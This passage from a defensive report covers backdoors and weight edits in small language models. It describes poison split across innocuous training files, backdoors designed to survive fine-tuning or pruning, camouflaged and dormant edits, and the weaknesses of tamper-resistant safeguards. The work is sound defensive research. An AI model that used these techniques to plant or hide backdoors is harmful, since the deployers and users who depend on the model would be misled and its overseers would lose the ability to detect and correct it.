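- With 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1), L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76.
- With 100,000 unrelated examples (q = 0), L stays at about 0.03.

The result of 0.76 is close to the measured 72%, but the researchers chose the constants, so the match is not independent evidence. The experiments do agree with the formula's dependence on q. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. Removing the names from the data also eliminated the effect.

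This finding matters to defenders mainly because checking training data in pieces can miss a backdoor. If the clinic trained a model on a suspicious file alone and saw nothing wrong, the same file could still produce a backdoor when combined with the clinic's own honest data. The experiments trained each model on both kinds of data in a single run, not one after the other, so they don't show whether fine-tuning an already backdoored model on clean data would strengthen the backdoor. The language models were small, with four and eight billion parameters, and nearly all the runs used LoRA.

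### Resistance depends on the repair

A change that survives one repair may be vulnerable to another, so the table groups the examples by the repair they resist. It also separates resistance that someone designed from resistance that comes from how the change was made.

| Repair | Designed to resist it | Resists it as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Cui and colleagues' persistent backdoor | Most MEMIT edits to GPT-J |
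| Removing components | No example in these studies | AlphaEdit's diffuse updates; backdoors that a model stores in several places |
| Inspection | Camouflaged updates; behaviour that stays dormant until fine-tuning | Poisoned data that seem harmless on their own |

AlphaEdit's edits are hard to remove because its designers added a projection to protect other knowledge, though fine-tuning usually weakens them more than it weakens MEMIT's. A hospital could use AlphaEdit for honest corrections, so an edit that is hard to remove is not evidence of an attack.

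In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) found that models encode the link between a backdoor's trigger and its output redundantly. This can also make backdoors resist component removal, because if several parts of a model can each produce the attacker's output, removing one may change nothing.

Crude forms of removal have worked poorly. Iwahana and colleagues deleted the smallest half of the weights in the LoRA module that carried the backdoor, and the attack still worked 71% to 92% of the time. When they rounded the weights to four bits, it worked 69% to 88% of the time. We can't infer from these results how well the bottom-rank cut would work, because that cut removes the largest pieces instead and their comparison did not include it.

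Whether an edit escapes detection also depends on what the defender inspects. Camouflage hides the subjects of a batch of edits but not how many there are. Tests of the model's answers before fine-tuning miss dormant behaviour, but comparing the weights with those of a trusted copy would show that they have already changed.

An editing method's side effects stay the same until someone changes the method, so a defender can measure them once and plan around them. Resistance that an attacker designs is harder to plan for, because the attacker can read about a repair and look for a change that survives it. A repair's success rate against standard attacks therefore probably overstates how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

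### How durable a weight change can be

Developers of open models have the reverse problem, since they want safety training to survive fine-tuning by strangers. Research on *tamper-resistant safeguards* therefore offers some evidence on how durable any change to the weights can be. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed such safeguards in 2024, but Qi and colleagues warned the same year that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are.

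Later work has not settled the matter. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied two safeguards: filtering dangerous material out of the original training data, and *circuit-breaking*, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when it starts to produce harmful output. It concluded that both are "useful – but not unbreakable" for open models. *TamperBench* (2026) describes evaluation as in crisis because studies use different attacks, assumptions and measures. It offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models. Developers seldom publish such tests. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

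Backdoors aren't necessarily as easy to remove as safeguards. Someone removing a safeguard can see it working, collect examples of the answers they want and keep training until the refusals stop. A defender facing a backdoor usually has neither the trigger nor an example of the bad output. With the trigger, the defender is in a position much more like the attacker's. Bouger and colleagues needed only 20 training steps to suppress a backdoor whose trigger they knew. The durability of the backdoors in these studies therefore seems to depend at least as much on what the defender doesn't know as on anything permanent in the weights.

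### Replacing the weights

Rolling back to clean reference weights removes persistent backdoors, diffuse edits and dormant behaviours, because all three exist only in the altered weights. The defender has to replace everything that changed, since a backdoor stored redundantly could survive in a layer that wasn't restored.

If the backdoor came from the clinic's own training files, restoring a clean model and then training it on the same files can put the backdoor back, even if each file looked harmless when the clinic tested it alone.
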